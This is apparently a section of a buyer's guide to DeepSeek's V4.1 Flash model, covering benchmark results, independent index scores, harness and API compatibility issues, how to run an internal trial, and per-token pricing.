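DeepSeek's figures are most useful for comparing its own models, since it could run all of them in the same way. V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, compared with 54.4 for V4 Flash, and 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 7.0. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they give companies already using V4 Flash good reason to try the newer model.

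The unflattering results also deserve some trust, because DeepSeek had no commercial reason to make its model look worse. It chose the settings, ran its model at maximum effort and still reported a score almost 20 points below Opus 5 on expert questions. A buyer whose work depends on expert knowledge can take that gap seriously without waiting for an outside test.

The favourable scores are better treated as the upper end of what to expect. A company that uses the "high" setting, a different harness or a shorter context may get lower scores. At an effort of 25, the model scored 82.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about eight points below the figure in the table. Its score on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 65.6% to 25.3%, although its GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.3 points.

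Average success rates also don't show how reliable a model is. A score of 75% could come from an agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one that has a 75% chance on every task. The first agent would succeed three times in a row on 75% of tasks, and the second on only 42%. The first is easier for a company to use, because the company can learn which jobs to give it. DeepSeek ran every DeepSWE task eight times, so it has the data to distinguish these cases, but it reported only the average.

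DeepSWE is nevertheless the easiest result for a buyer to check, because DeepSeek published step-by-step instructions for reproducing it with both mini-SWE and its own harness. A company could run the test through the host it intends to use. If the launch weights scored far below 74.2, that would point to a fault in the setup, such as a wrong prompt format or a lower effort setting. The company could then fix the fault before using the model for its own work.

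## Independent measurements against other low-cost models

Artificial Analysis has run both versions of V4.1 Flash through the same tests as several hundred other models. Its Intelligence Index combines the results into one score out of 100. The launch version scored 40, ahead of the much larger V4 Pro, according to a post by the firm reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave the October version 45, the second-highest score among about 120 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. The median for that group was 19.

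The October version is fast but wordy. It wrote 230 tokens per second, about three times the median of 78, and used 210 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 140 million. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap closed model, wrote 120 tokens per second and used 154 million tokens on nearly the same tests. V4.1 Flash therefore writes about 36% more than Luna but spends roughly 30% less time writing. These figures are for maximum reasoning effort.

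### How the index is built, and why a 50 can be worse than a 40

Version 4.3.2 of the index, which produced the score of 45, draws on ten tests. AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and AutomationBench-AA cover office work done by agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode cover programming. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions, and CritPt consists of physics problems. GDP.pdf and AA-LCR cover work with long documents. AA-Omniscience measures factual knowledge and how often a model invents an answer.

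Version 4.3 of the index gives agent work and general ability 30% of the weight each, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each, according to the firm's announcement, carried by the newsletter The Code. Tests with private tasks or answers make up 45% of the weight, which makes the index harder to game than a set of public benchmarks, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen.

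Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, which DeepSeek could not claim for the rivals in its own table. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the grading. In GDPval-AA, for instance, models produce files for 220 work tasks from 44 occupations. A judge model, picked from a panel of three, compares two models' files for the same task without being told which model made which. The firm converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

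The firm also revises the index often, so comparing old scores with new ones can be misleading. V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. The same model, unchanged, scored 35 on version 4.3. The older version included GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which strong models had little room left to improve, while the newer one contained harder agent tasks.

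Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are not directly comparable. V4.1 Flash scored 40 on version 4.3, five points more than V4 Flash, even though V4 Flash had scored 50 on an earlier version. Subtracting a fixed number would not correct for the change, because the drop varies by model. V4 Flash lost 15 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13, falling from the 51 that Artificial Analysis reported in July for version 4.1 to 38 on version 4.3. For this reason, Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, keeps scores from different versions in separate fields of his gallery of model designs.

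Smaller revisions matter too. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives the launch version a score of 39, down from 40, on the same ten tests on which the October version scored 45. October's improvement was therefore closer to six points than five.

### The low-cost field on version 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 on 27 October. It has nine tests and divides the weight equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Scores fell again, and the October version of V4.1 Flash went from 45 to 33. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed these results for open-weight models on version 5.0.1:

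| Model | Developer | Index | Minutes per task | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, October version | DeepSeek | 33 | 13.1 | 177 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 32 | 22.2 | 89 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 31 | 21.4 | 117 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | 35.8 | 56 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI | 30 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | 18.4 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 20 | 38.8 | 47 |

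Inkling 2 Small, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ling 3.1 Flash cost about as much per token as V4.1 Flash, so they are its closest competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on the list, at 46, but costs more than eight times as much.

The top five are too close to rank with confidence. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the score of a model that solves about 40% of them has a typical error of about six points. At a weight of 10%, this error alone moves the total by 0.6 points, and several of the other tests are about as small. The difference in speed is much clearer, as V4.1 Flash finishes a task in about 60% of the time that GLM-5.3 or Inkling 2 Small needs.

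The speed of 177 tokens per second is lower than the 230 reported earlier, at least partly because by November the firm was including the wait for the first token in its calculation. The service itself may not have slowed down.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.AI with lower list prices than V4.1 Flash, scored 28 on version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. That version replaced Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1, so the score does not belong in the table, though that change alone is unlikely to explain a five-point gap. GLM-5.3-Flash also took 42.7 minutes per task, more than three times as long as V4.1 Flash. In September, a vendor's snapshot gave it a score of 41.9, slightly above the launch version of V4.1 Flash, but Artificial Analysis' page does not show that score, so it is best left out of a decision.

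GPT-5.6 Luna scored two points below the launch version on version 4.3 of the index. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Luna, which took 0.6 minutes per task at low effort, the shortest time of any model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. A company with many short, simple jobs might value that speed more than a few points on the index. The November list of open models omits MiniMax-M3 and MiMo-V2.5, two other cheap models, so a company interested in either would have to rely on its own trial.

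None of V4.1 Flash, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 is best at every type of work, and most of the gaps between them are small. In early November, Artificial Analysis gave the October version of V4.1 Flash the same score as Gemini 3.8 Flash, 42, for finance and accounting. Gemini was ahead on legal work, 42 to 38, and V4.1 Flash was ahead on strategy and operations, 49 to 47. Haiku 5.5 beat V4.1 Flash by five points on engineering and trailed it by ten on operations.

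### Equal totals, different strengths

The launch version of V4.1 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.5 show how much a single total can hide. Grok 4.5 is a more expensive model, and the two were one point apart on the index. Their results on the individual tests come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*:

| Test | What it measures | V4.1 Flash, launch version | Grok 4.5 |
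|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | All ten tests | 40 | 39 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects (Elo) | 1424 | 1283 |
| GDPval-AA | Work tasks from many occupations (Elo) | 1632 | 1430 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 69% | 58% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Hard jobs using typed commands | 27% | 11% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 84% | 79% |
| GDP.pdf | Fully correct answers about professional documents | 13% | 19% |
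| AA-Omniscience | Right answers minus invented ones | −5 | 25 |

V4.1 Flash is the better choice here for an agent that updates customer records, but Grok 4.5 is much better for answering staff questions from memory.

AA-Omniscience scores run from −100 to 100. A model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones and scores zero for declining to answer. The launch version scored −5, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. This fits DeepSeek's own finding that the model is weak on factual recall. It also shows that the model answers questions it should decline, since declining them all would have scored zero. A company should therefore instruct the model to say when the documents provided don't contain the answer.

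The marking explains the apparent contradiction between the two document tests. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages, with 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. If a model met each criterion 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 13% of the tasks. The launch version's 13% pass rate is therefore compatible with answers that are mostly right. Such answers may be good enough for a first draft that an accountant will check, but not for a figure that goes into a contract without being checked.

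AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. A model gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but no credit if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. This rule is sensible for business software because an agent that updates nine records correctly but deletes a tenth should not get 90% credit.

An average can mislead even for a single model. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26 on version 5.0, but Raschka calculated category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A buyer with one narrow task would learn little from the total, because three quarters of it comes from other kinds of work.

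### Finance, healthcare and tax

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a series of tests called DAYJOB in which agents carry out long professional assignments. The tax test has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and the agent has to look through a client's records, spot problems the client may have missed and prepare the work. An attempt passes if it meets a 95% threshold on the marking criteria. The leaderboard gives no task count for finance or healthcare. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* lists the following pass rates, in per cent:

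| Model | Finance | Healthcare | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 9.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 14.3 | – | – |
| V4.1 Flash, October version | 12.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7.3 | 1.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.8 | 1.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.3 | 1.6 | – |

V4.1 Flash did better than most of the other low-cost models but still failed at least seven out of eight assignments in every field. A company choosing among low-cost models for this kind of work would be choosing between models that usually fail. The more relevant comparison is with Opus 5.5, which passed more than three times as often as V4.1 Flash in finance and eight times as often in healthcare.

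The tax scores don't show which low-cost model is better, because the gap between 1.2% and 0.4% amounts to less than half an assignment out of 50. The finance results are more informative, partly because they agree with Artificial Analysis's index on several points. Both place V4.1 Flash slightly above GLM-5.3 and well above GLM-5.3-Flash. Inkling 2 Small is slightly behind V4.1 Flash on the index but slightly ahead in finance, so it is worth including in any trial of V4.1 Flash for financial work.

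### Where outside results match DeepSeek's

Independent measurements closely match some of DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek reported a score of 39.1 for the launch version on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis measured 39% in its own run of 2,158 text questions. The test uses no agent harness, which leaves less room for differences in setup.

Results for agents vary more. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 27%, compared with DeepSeek's 31.2%. Artificial Analysis used the mini-swe-agent harness and DeepSeek used its own, which could explain the four-point gap, but with 66 tasks it could also be chance. On AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis measured 69% and DeepSeek 54.8%, but the scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis used a private set of tasks and its own scoring rule. The 16-point gap between DeepSeek's and Vals AI's scores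 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 remains the largest on a test of coding agents.

DeepSeek's score of 78.9 on Chartography also looks high compared with the leaderboard of Surge AI, which made the test. The best model there, Gemini 4 Argon, has 71.6%, and GPT-6 Astra has 71%. It seems unlikely that a low-cost model reads charts better than either. DeepSeek ran the test through Claude Code, and tools for enlarging or measuring parts of an image might explain much of the difference. A company that needs to read charts should not expect 78.9 from a plain API call.

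Outside tests support DeepSeek's claim that V4.1 Flash improved on its older models. It beat V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index at launch, and its October version scored 12.5% on Surge AI's finance test, compared with 3.5% for V4 Pro and 0.3% for V4 Flash. The tests give much less support to the idea that it matches the leading closed models. On the finance test it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (11.8%), but Opus 5 scored 23.8%. On launch day, Franzen summarised the first outside evidence as supporting the model's price-performance but showing no clear lead in intelligence, and later results are consistent with this.

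### A trial with 100 of the company's own tasks

None of these tests includes the company's own code, documents or standards. A trial with 100 tasks can cover these at modest cost, and Artificial Analysis's methods are a good template for it.

The tasks should be a random sample of recently finished jobs, drawn before anyone has seen a result. If a manager picks them, the sample will lean towards jobs that seem suitable for AI. For the billing software, someone would restore the code to its state before each repair and remove the Git history, as DeepSeek did in its own tests. A trial run on about ten extra tasks, kept out of the results, would help catch wrong prompt formats and missing permissions.

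Each model then gets the same harness, tools, instructions and time limit. Reasoning effort should be set at the level the company would pay for. Artificial Analysis caps most of its agent tests at 500 rounds or more and retries failed API calls so that an outage doesn't count as a wrong answer. A company should do the same but also record the outages, because they will matter to its staff later.

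Before the first run, the developers write down what makes a result acceptable and which mistakes rule it out. For example, a repair that fixes the failing test but changes other customers' invoices should fail. A colleague removes the models' names and shuffles the results so the graders don't know which model produced which. Two people should grade the same 20 results separately. If they often disagree, the criteria are too vague and need rewriting before grading continues.

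Even a careful trial of this size leaves a wide margin of error. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about nine percentage points either way. Its true success rate on that kind of work could therefore be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it to 4.5 points would take 400 tasks.

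If V4.1 Flash passed 70 of 100 tasks and a rival passed 62 of a different 100, the margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about 13 points. Testing both models on the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because only tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect the comparison. If V4.1 Flash alone passed ten tasks and the rival alone passed two, the margin would be about seven points, and V4.1 Flash would probably be the better model for this work. If those counts were 15 and seven, the lead would still be eight points but the margin would be about nine, so chance could explain the lead.

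Running each task three times shows whether a model is dependable, but 100 tasks run three times are not equivalent to 300 different tasks. The repeats reduce the effect of chance variation between attempts, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen for the sample. In its test of spreadsheet and document analysis, Artificial Analysis makes five attempts at each of 80 tasks and measures how often the model succeeds in all five. A company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised would benefit from reporting a similar figure alongside the average.

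If the trial shows no clear difference in performance between two models, the company can choose the one with the lower cost per accepted task, provided it recorded tokens, running time and the time people spent checking results. It should also keep the tasks and grading notes so that, when DeepSeek puts a new model behind the same API name, it can test within a day or two whether that model still handles the company's work.

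## Tests and documentation on compatibility with existing tools

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, has the most useful evidence on how much the choice of harness matters. The company ran the launch version through two coding tests in eight harness configurations, changing only the harness and keeping the weights, tasks and sampling settings the same. It again ran the model at maximum effort, with eight attempts per DeepSWE task and three per Terminal-Bench 2.1 task.

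| Harness | Tools the model gets | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | One, for running commands | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | One, for running commands | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard mode | 26, including web search | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | Its normal set | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | One, for running short programs that can use 24 others | 67.6 | 85.8 |
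| Pi | File and command tools, plus search | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | Its normal set, with adapted definitions | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | File and command tools, plus delegation to helper agents | 65.5 | 85.0 |

Across the eight harnesses, the best and worst results are 8.7 points apart on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities "transfer well" between harnesses, and the model did work in all eight. But about 26 of every 100 DeepSWE attempts fail under mini-SWE and about 34 under Codex, so someone using Codex would have about a third more failures to catch and redo.

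Gaps of about one point mean little, because the four versions of Claude Code that DeepSeek also tested scored between 68.4 and 69.8 on DeepSWE. The table uses the version with the highest score; the average was 68.9. Pi, Codex and OpenCode are therefore effectively level on DeepSWE, and Claude Code is about three points ahead. The small spread also suggests that companies whose developers update Claude Code every week or two won't see large changes in performance.

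### What could cause the spread

Each harness has its own instructions, tools, method of shortening long conversations and rule for deciding when a job is over. DeepSeek changed all of these at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of each, though they contain some clues.

The two configurations with a single command tool came first and second on both tests. Within DeepSeek's own harness, going from one tool in Minimal mode to 26 in Standard mode lowered the score by 2.1 points on DeepSWE and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each extra tool adds text to the prompt and gives the model another chance to pick the wrong tool. The Terminal-Bench runs also had no network access, so the web tools in Standard mode were useless there.

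Training may also matter. DeepSeek did much of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, in Minimal mode. It also used OpenCode, Pi, the other two modes of its own harness and several versions of Claude Code, but it doesn't mention Codex. Familiarity with a tool can't fully explain the results, though, because the model trained in OpenCode, which still has the lowest DeepSWE score. DeepSeek's launch announcement even lists OpenCode as an official partner that "fully" supports the model. A company should take that to mean that the two products work together, not that they get the best results.

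Another possible cause is how a run ends. mini-SWE requires a tool call in every round and a special marker at the end, so the model can't accidentally end a run by commenting on its progress.

### If the company will not change its harness

For a company committed to Codex, 66 is a better first estimate of the launch version's DeepSWE score than 74. Even 66 may be optimistic, because DeepSeek adapted Codex's tool definitions, and a normal installation may allow less context and fewer rounds than DeepSeek did.

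That company can't use the comparison to decide whether to switch models, because DeepSeek tested no rival models in the same eight configurations. V4.1 Flash scored 65.6 under Codex, below the scores DeepSeek listed for Kimi K3 (67.5) and GLM-5.3 (66.9). But those models' scores might drop just as much under Codex, and only a trial under Codex would show whether they do.

The best effort setting also depends on the harness. In DeepSeek's tests of three harnesses, extra effort raised DeepSWE scores least in Claude Code and most in Minimal mode, where it also added the most tokens. In most of the six combinations of harness and test, the success rate levelled off or dipped at some point as effort increased. Claude Code users may therefore lose little by choosing a lower setting, which would also save tokens.

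A simple test is to switch off the tools that the company's agents rarely use and rerun the same tasks. If the number of tools is part of the problem, the model should regain some of the lost points without a change of harness.

### Three request formats, and settings that have no effect

DeepSeek's API accepts requests in three formats: OpenAI's Chat Completions, OpenAI's newer Responses format (which DeepSeek added for Codex), and Anthropic's Messages format (which Claude Code uses). In the simplest case, a developer can connect a tool by entering a new server address, key and model name.

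A program can connect to DeepSeek successfully even if some of its settings don't work. DeepSeek rejects some unsupported settings with an error, which a developer will probably notice on the first day. It silently ignores others so that existing programs can connect without changes, and those can go unnoticed for weeks.

DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* lists the error mark that a harness attaches to a failed tool's result among the ignored fields. If the billing agent runs a command that crashes without printing anything, the harness returns an empty result marked as an error. DeepSeek drops the mark, so the model receives only an empty result, which it could easily mistake for success. The harness therefore needs to describe the failure in the text of the result.

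Conversation history can be lost in a similar way. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers, so a program may send only the newest message and a reference to the previous answer. DeepSeek's *Using the Responses API* explained in September that DeepSeek stores nothing and ignores the reference. The program would get a fluent answer from a model that had not seen the earlier messages. DeepSeek also ignored the setting that limits how many tools the model may call, so a company that relies on that limit has to enforce it in its own software.

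DeepSeek fixes the temperature at 1.0 while the model is thinking, so a company that sets it to zero to make invoice processing more repeatable will still see answers vary. The output limit does not always cap spending either, because DeepSeek may raise it for some requests from Claude Code and OpenCode.

A more basic risk for Claude Code users is testing the wrong model. When a request in Anthropic's format asks for a Claude model, DeepSeek substitutes one of its own. It uses V4 Pro, at V4 Pro's price, for names that begin with "claude-opus", and V4.1 Flash for Sonnet and Haiku names. A team that changes the address and key but leaves an Opus name in its settings will therefore evaluate V4 Pro. Results on tasks with screenshots will also suffer, because V4 Pro receives a short note in place of each image. Setting the model name to deepseek-flash avoids both problems.

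### Tool calls

Some programs force the model to call a particular tool. An invoice system might do this so that the model always fills in a form instead of replying with a paragraph. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, DeepSeek refuses such requests in thinking mode, which is on by default. It also refuses them in Anthropic's format when all the tools belong to the customer. The developer can turn thinking off for that step, and perhaps lose some accuracy, or let the model choose whether to call the tool and have the program retry if no form arrives.

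An agent that offers the model tools through the Chat Completions format must also send back all of the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, even from rounds in which the model called no tool. If the reasoning is missing, the request fails, according to DeepSeek's Chinese-language guide to thinking mode. In Anthropic's format, DeepSeek tries to recover missing reasoning from the identifiers of the tool calls, but it advises developers not to depend on this. An agent that discards reasoning to save space may therefore work in a short demonstration but fail in a longer job.

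Tencent Cloud, which sells access to the same model, tells customers to send back only the answer, without the reasoning. This matches DeepSeek's rule for conversations without tools, but an agent that uses tools could fail on DeepSeek's own API if it follows this advice. Code that works with one host therefore needs retesting before it moves to another.

The contents of a tool call can be wrong too. DeepSeek warns that the model doesn't always write valid JSON, the structured text format that programs use for tool arguments, and may invent arguments the tool doesn't have. A strict mode, still in beta, forces calls to match the tool's definition. According to DeepSeek's *Tool Calls*, the definition must make every field required, forbid extra fields, and set no minimum or maximum length for text or lists. Many companies have tools with optional fields and would have to rewrite those definitions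 first.

The choice of format matters for companies with dozens or hundreds of tools. In the Responses and Anthropic formats, V4.1 Flash can start with a few tools and load others during the conversation. DeepSeek adds each new definition after the existing text, so the cached part of the prompt stays valid. Chat Completions lacks this feature, so a program that uses it has to either send every tool at the start or change the list during the conversation. Changing the list alters the beginning of the prompt, which can stop DeepSeek from reusing the cache.

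### Structured output, images and limits

Many business programs need an answer in a fixed structure, such as an invoice number, a date and an amount. Chat Completions has a JSON mode for this, but it guarantees only valid JSON, not the right fields. The developer must also ask for JSON in the prompt. If the model writes something else, DeepSeek replaces it with spaces and can still report that the answer finished normally. A program that checks only the completion status would store a blank record.

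According to DeepSeek's *Responses API*, the Responses format is stricter and lets a developer supply a schema, which describes the fields the output must contain. In Anthropic's format, DeepSeek supports only one output setting, reasoning effort, so a program that relies on Anthropic's schema option would need another method.

All three formats accept JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP images, both from users and in tool results, so an agent can take a screenshot of a web page and inspect it. In the Responses format, images cause an error if they appear in system messages (the standing instructions) or in the model's own earlier messages. In September, DeepSeek allowed up to 600 images per request and up to 32 MiB for an image sent inside the request itself.

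Resolution may be a bigger constraint than file size. The model's image component handles up to about 1,344 by 1,344 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is roughly 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, so the model would work from about a fifth of them. Cutting the page into sections may give better results for dense tables or small print, and is worth testing. DeepSeek's cheaper "low" setting shrinks images to 512 by 512 pixels, which is unlikely to suit scanned documents.

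V4.1 Flash can write up to 393,216 tokens in one answer, but only if the request allows it. Without an explicit limit, DeepSeek stops the answer at about 8,000 tokens with thinking off, 64,000 with thinking on and 128,000 at maximum effort. In its launch description, which AMAImedia reproduces, DeepSeek recommends a limit of at least 256,000. Routine requests need far less, but an agent on a long job could reach the default limit.

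### No standard chat template

A company that runs the weights itself has to format the model's input, which DeepSeek's API does automatically. The model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, with markers that show where each message starts, who wrote it and which tools are available. Serving software normally builds that string from a chat template. Doets noted that the launch version lacked a template in the usual format, and the October version lacks one too.

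DeepSeek supplies a Python program instead of a template, with test cases that cover tool calls, images and reasoning effort. The vLLM guide works around the missing template with a start-up option that selects the V4.1 prompt format. Its sample command also sets separate parsers for tool calls and reasoning, and enables automatic tool calling.

AMAImedia's model page gives a much shorter vLLM command with none of these options. A developer who copies it may get a server that starts and produces text but can't run an agent. The page's sample request also limits the answer to 512 tokens, which is very little for a model that generates reasoning before its answer.

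### Tool calls in DeepSeek's own tags

Most harnesses require tool calls in JSON. V4.1 Flash writes them in DSML, DeepSeek's own tag format, so the serving software has to translate them. Without a matching parser, a request to open an invoice file, for example, reaches the harness as ordinary text. The harness detects no tool call and ends the run as if the model had finished. In a trial, this would look like the model stopping after one step.

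Translation can also go wrong in less obvious ways. DeepSeek's V4 version of the format gives each argument its own tag and a flag for whether the value is text, as vLLM's code for that model shows. If a parser ignored the flag and treated the customer number 00417 as a numeric value, the agent would look up customer 417. A company that writes its own parser, or adapts an old one, should test values like this.

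### The same effort label, different settings

The word "high" sets reasoning effort to 75 on DeepSeek's API and to 50 in vLLM. The values differ because vLLM follows DeepSeek's published prompt code, which uses a different scale from DeepSeek's own API.

| Label in the request | Effort on DeepSeek's API | Effort in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| none | Thinking off | Thinking off |
| minimal | 50 | Rejected |
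| low | 50 | 25 |
| medium | 75 | Rejected |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | 75 | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |
| No label | 75 | 50 |

A company could test the model on DeepSeek's API, move to its own servers with the same settings, and get shorter reasoning and worse results on difficult tasks. It might then blame the hardware or the compressed number formats. Omitting the setting doesn't help, because the defaults also differ.

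vLLM recommends sending a number, so 75 reproduces "high" on DeepSeek's API. The label "xhigh" happens to work too, since it leads to 75 in both places. Programs that send "medium" need more attention, because DeepSeek quietly converts it to "high" and vLLM refuses the request.

Hosts may also treat the effort labels differently. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* shows that this host accepts all seven labels in the table for V4.1 Flash, including the two that vLLM rejects. The labels therefore won't cause an error there, but their acceptance doesn't show which effort each one sets. Before comparing two hosts, a buyer should send both the same few problems and count the reasoning tokens.

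### When the answer comes back empty

Thinking is on by default in vLLM, as it is on DeepSeek's API, and reasoning counts towards the output limit. If a program asks for a one-word classification and allows 100 tokens, the model may use all of them on reasoning and return an empty answer, with a status showing that the output reached its limit. vLLM warns that the model looks broken when this happens, although it is working normally.

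The problem is most likely to occur in older programs, whose developers set low token limits for models that answered immediately. Tencent Cloud suggests a limit of at least 2,048 tokens for thinking mode, and 1,024 to 4,096 for general tasks. In DeepSeek's tests on AIME 2026, the average response was about 4,600 tokens even at an effort of 25, and 11,400 at maximum. Sorting emails should take far fewer. But a limit that is enough for most requests can still result in blank responses to the hardest ones, which may be the ones the company most wanted help with.

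For simple classification, turning thinking off is usually the better remedy. Harder tasks need a higher limit. Either way, the program should record why each answer ended, because a blank answer caused by reaching the limit needs a different fix from one caused by DeepSeek replacing invalid JSON with spaces.

### What deepseek-recipe solves

DeepSeek addresses part of this with deepseek-recipe, a free set of software libraries released with the model. A developer can pass in a request in any of the three formats. The libraries convert it to a common form, build the prompt for V4 or V4.1, and turn the model's output into a normal response, including reasoning and tool calls. They are written in Rust and can be used from Python.

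The library handles the missing template and the unusual tags, which are the parts a company is most likely to get wrong on its own. It doesn't run the model, execute tools or handle network connections. The developer still has to choose a sensible output limit and check which effort each label produces, and the library can't make the model score as well in Codex as it does in mini-SWE.

Companies that use vLLM may not need deepseek-recipe to serve the model, because vLLM has its own V4.1 prompt code and parsers. They could still use it to check the prompt format. If vLLM and deepseek-recipe turn the same conversation into the same tokens, the format is probably right. If the tokens differ, the first difference shows where to look. The library would be more valuable to a company building its own gateway between several harnesses and one model server.

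### Compatibility tests, in order

The tests that need the fewest resources should come first, because a mistake in the prompt format or effort setting would invalidate the results of every later test. A team that uses a hosted service can skip the second test.

1. Send one text question and one image, and confirm which model answered. vLLM suggests asking for 17 × 19, which is 323. The image needs its own request because it passes through a separate part of the model, and a server started in text-only mode doesn't load that part.
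2. Convert several real conversations into tokens with the serving software and with DeepSeek's reference code, and compare the results. Include one with tools and one with an image.
3. Send the same moderately hard problem at every effort label the company's programs use. Record the reasoning tokens, the length of the answer and the reason it ended, then repeat with the lowest output limit found in existing code.
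4. Run a short job with harmless tools in the company's harness. It should include a text value with leading zeros, two calls in one round, a tool that fails without a message and enough rounds to show whether the harness returns the reasoning correctly.
5. Request structured output with the company's real schemas, including optional fields, and check the content as well as the completion status.
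6. Let an agent work long enough for the harness to shorten the conversation. Break the connection once, and check afterwards that the agent still knows its instructions and that most of the input was billed as cached.
7. Do the practice run on about ten extra tasks, and include the company's present model. If V4.1 Flash fails jobs that the other model finds easy, read the logs for ignored settings and lost tool calls before starting the full trial.

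## Published prices and the cost of an accepted task

DeepSeek charges for V4.1 Flash by the token and doubles its rates during peak hours.

| Price per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 |

According to Franzen, peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. They cover 35 of the 168 hours in a week. The windows follow the working day in Beijing, so customers further west avoid most of them.

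| City | Peak hours in December, local time | Hours that fall between 9:00 and 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 09:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 | 6 |
| Mumbai | 06:30–09:30 and 11:30–15:30 | 4.5 |
| Berlin | 02:00–05:00 and 07:00–11:00 | 2 |
| London | 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 | 1 |
| New York | 20:00–23:00 and 01:00–05:00 | 0 |
| San Francisco | 17:00–20:00 and 22:00–02:00 | 0 |

In summer, the peak windows fall an hour later in local time in Europe and the United States, so they cover three hours of the working day in Berlin. The days also follow UTC, so Sunday evening in New York is peak time but Friday evening is not.

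DeepSeek kept its rates the same when it switched to the October version, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a post by Yotta Labs, which rents out GPUs and sells access to rival models. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a catalogue page from mid-October or later that compares hosts, lists the same rates and hours for DeepSeek. Most of the other hosts in that catalogue charge the same price all day.

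### Price changes since July

The September rates, which DeepSeek promoted and Doets reported as a price cut, were lower than August's but not lower than July's.

DeepSeek started a price war in May with a permanent 75% discount on its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026, South China Morning Post). At the end of June it announced the peak surcharge. In August it raised its prices, taking V4 Flash output from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the full rates that applied just before V4.1 Flash came out.

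| Price per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, late July | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, before 10 September (off-peak / peak) | $0.007 / $0.014 | $0.22 / $0.44 | $0.66 / $1.32 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September (off-peak / peak) | $0.003 / $0.006 | $0.15 / $0.30 | $0.60 / $1.20 |

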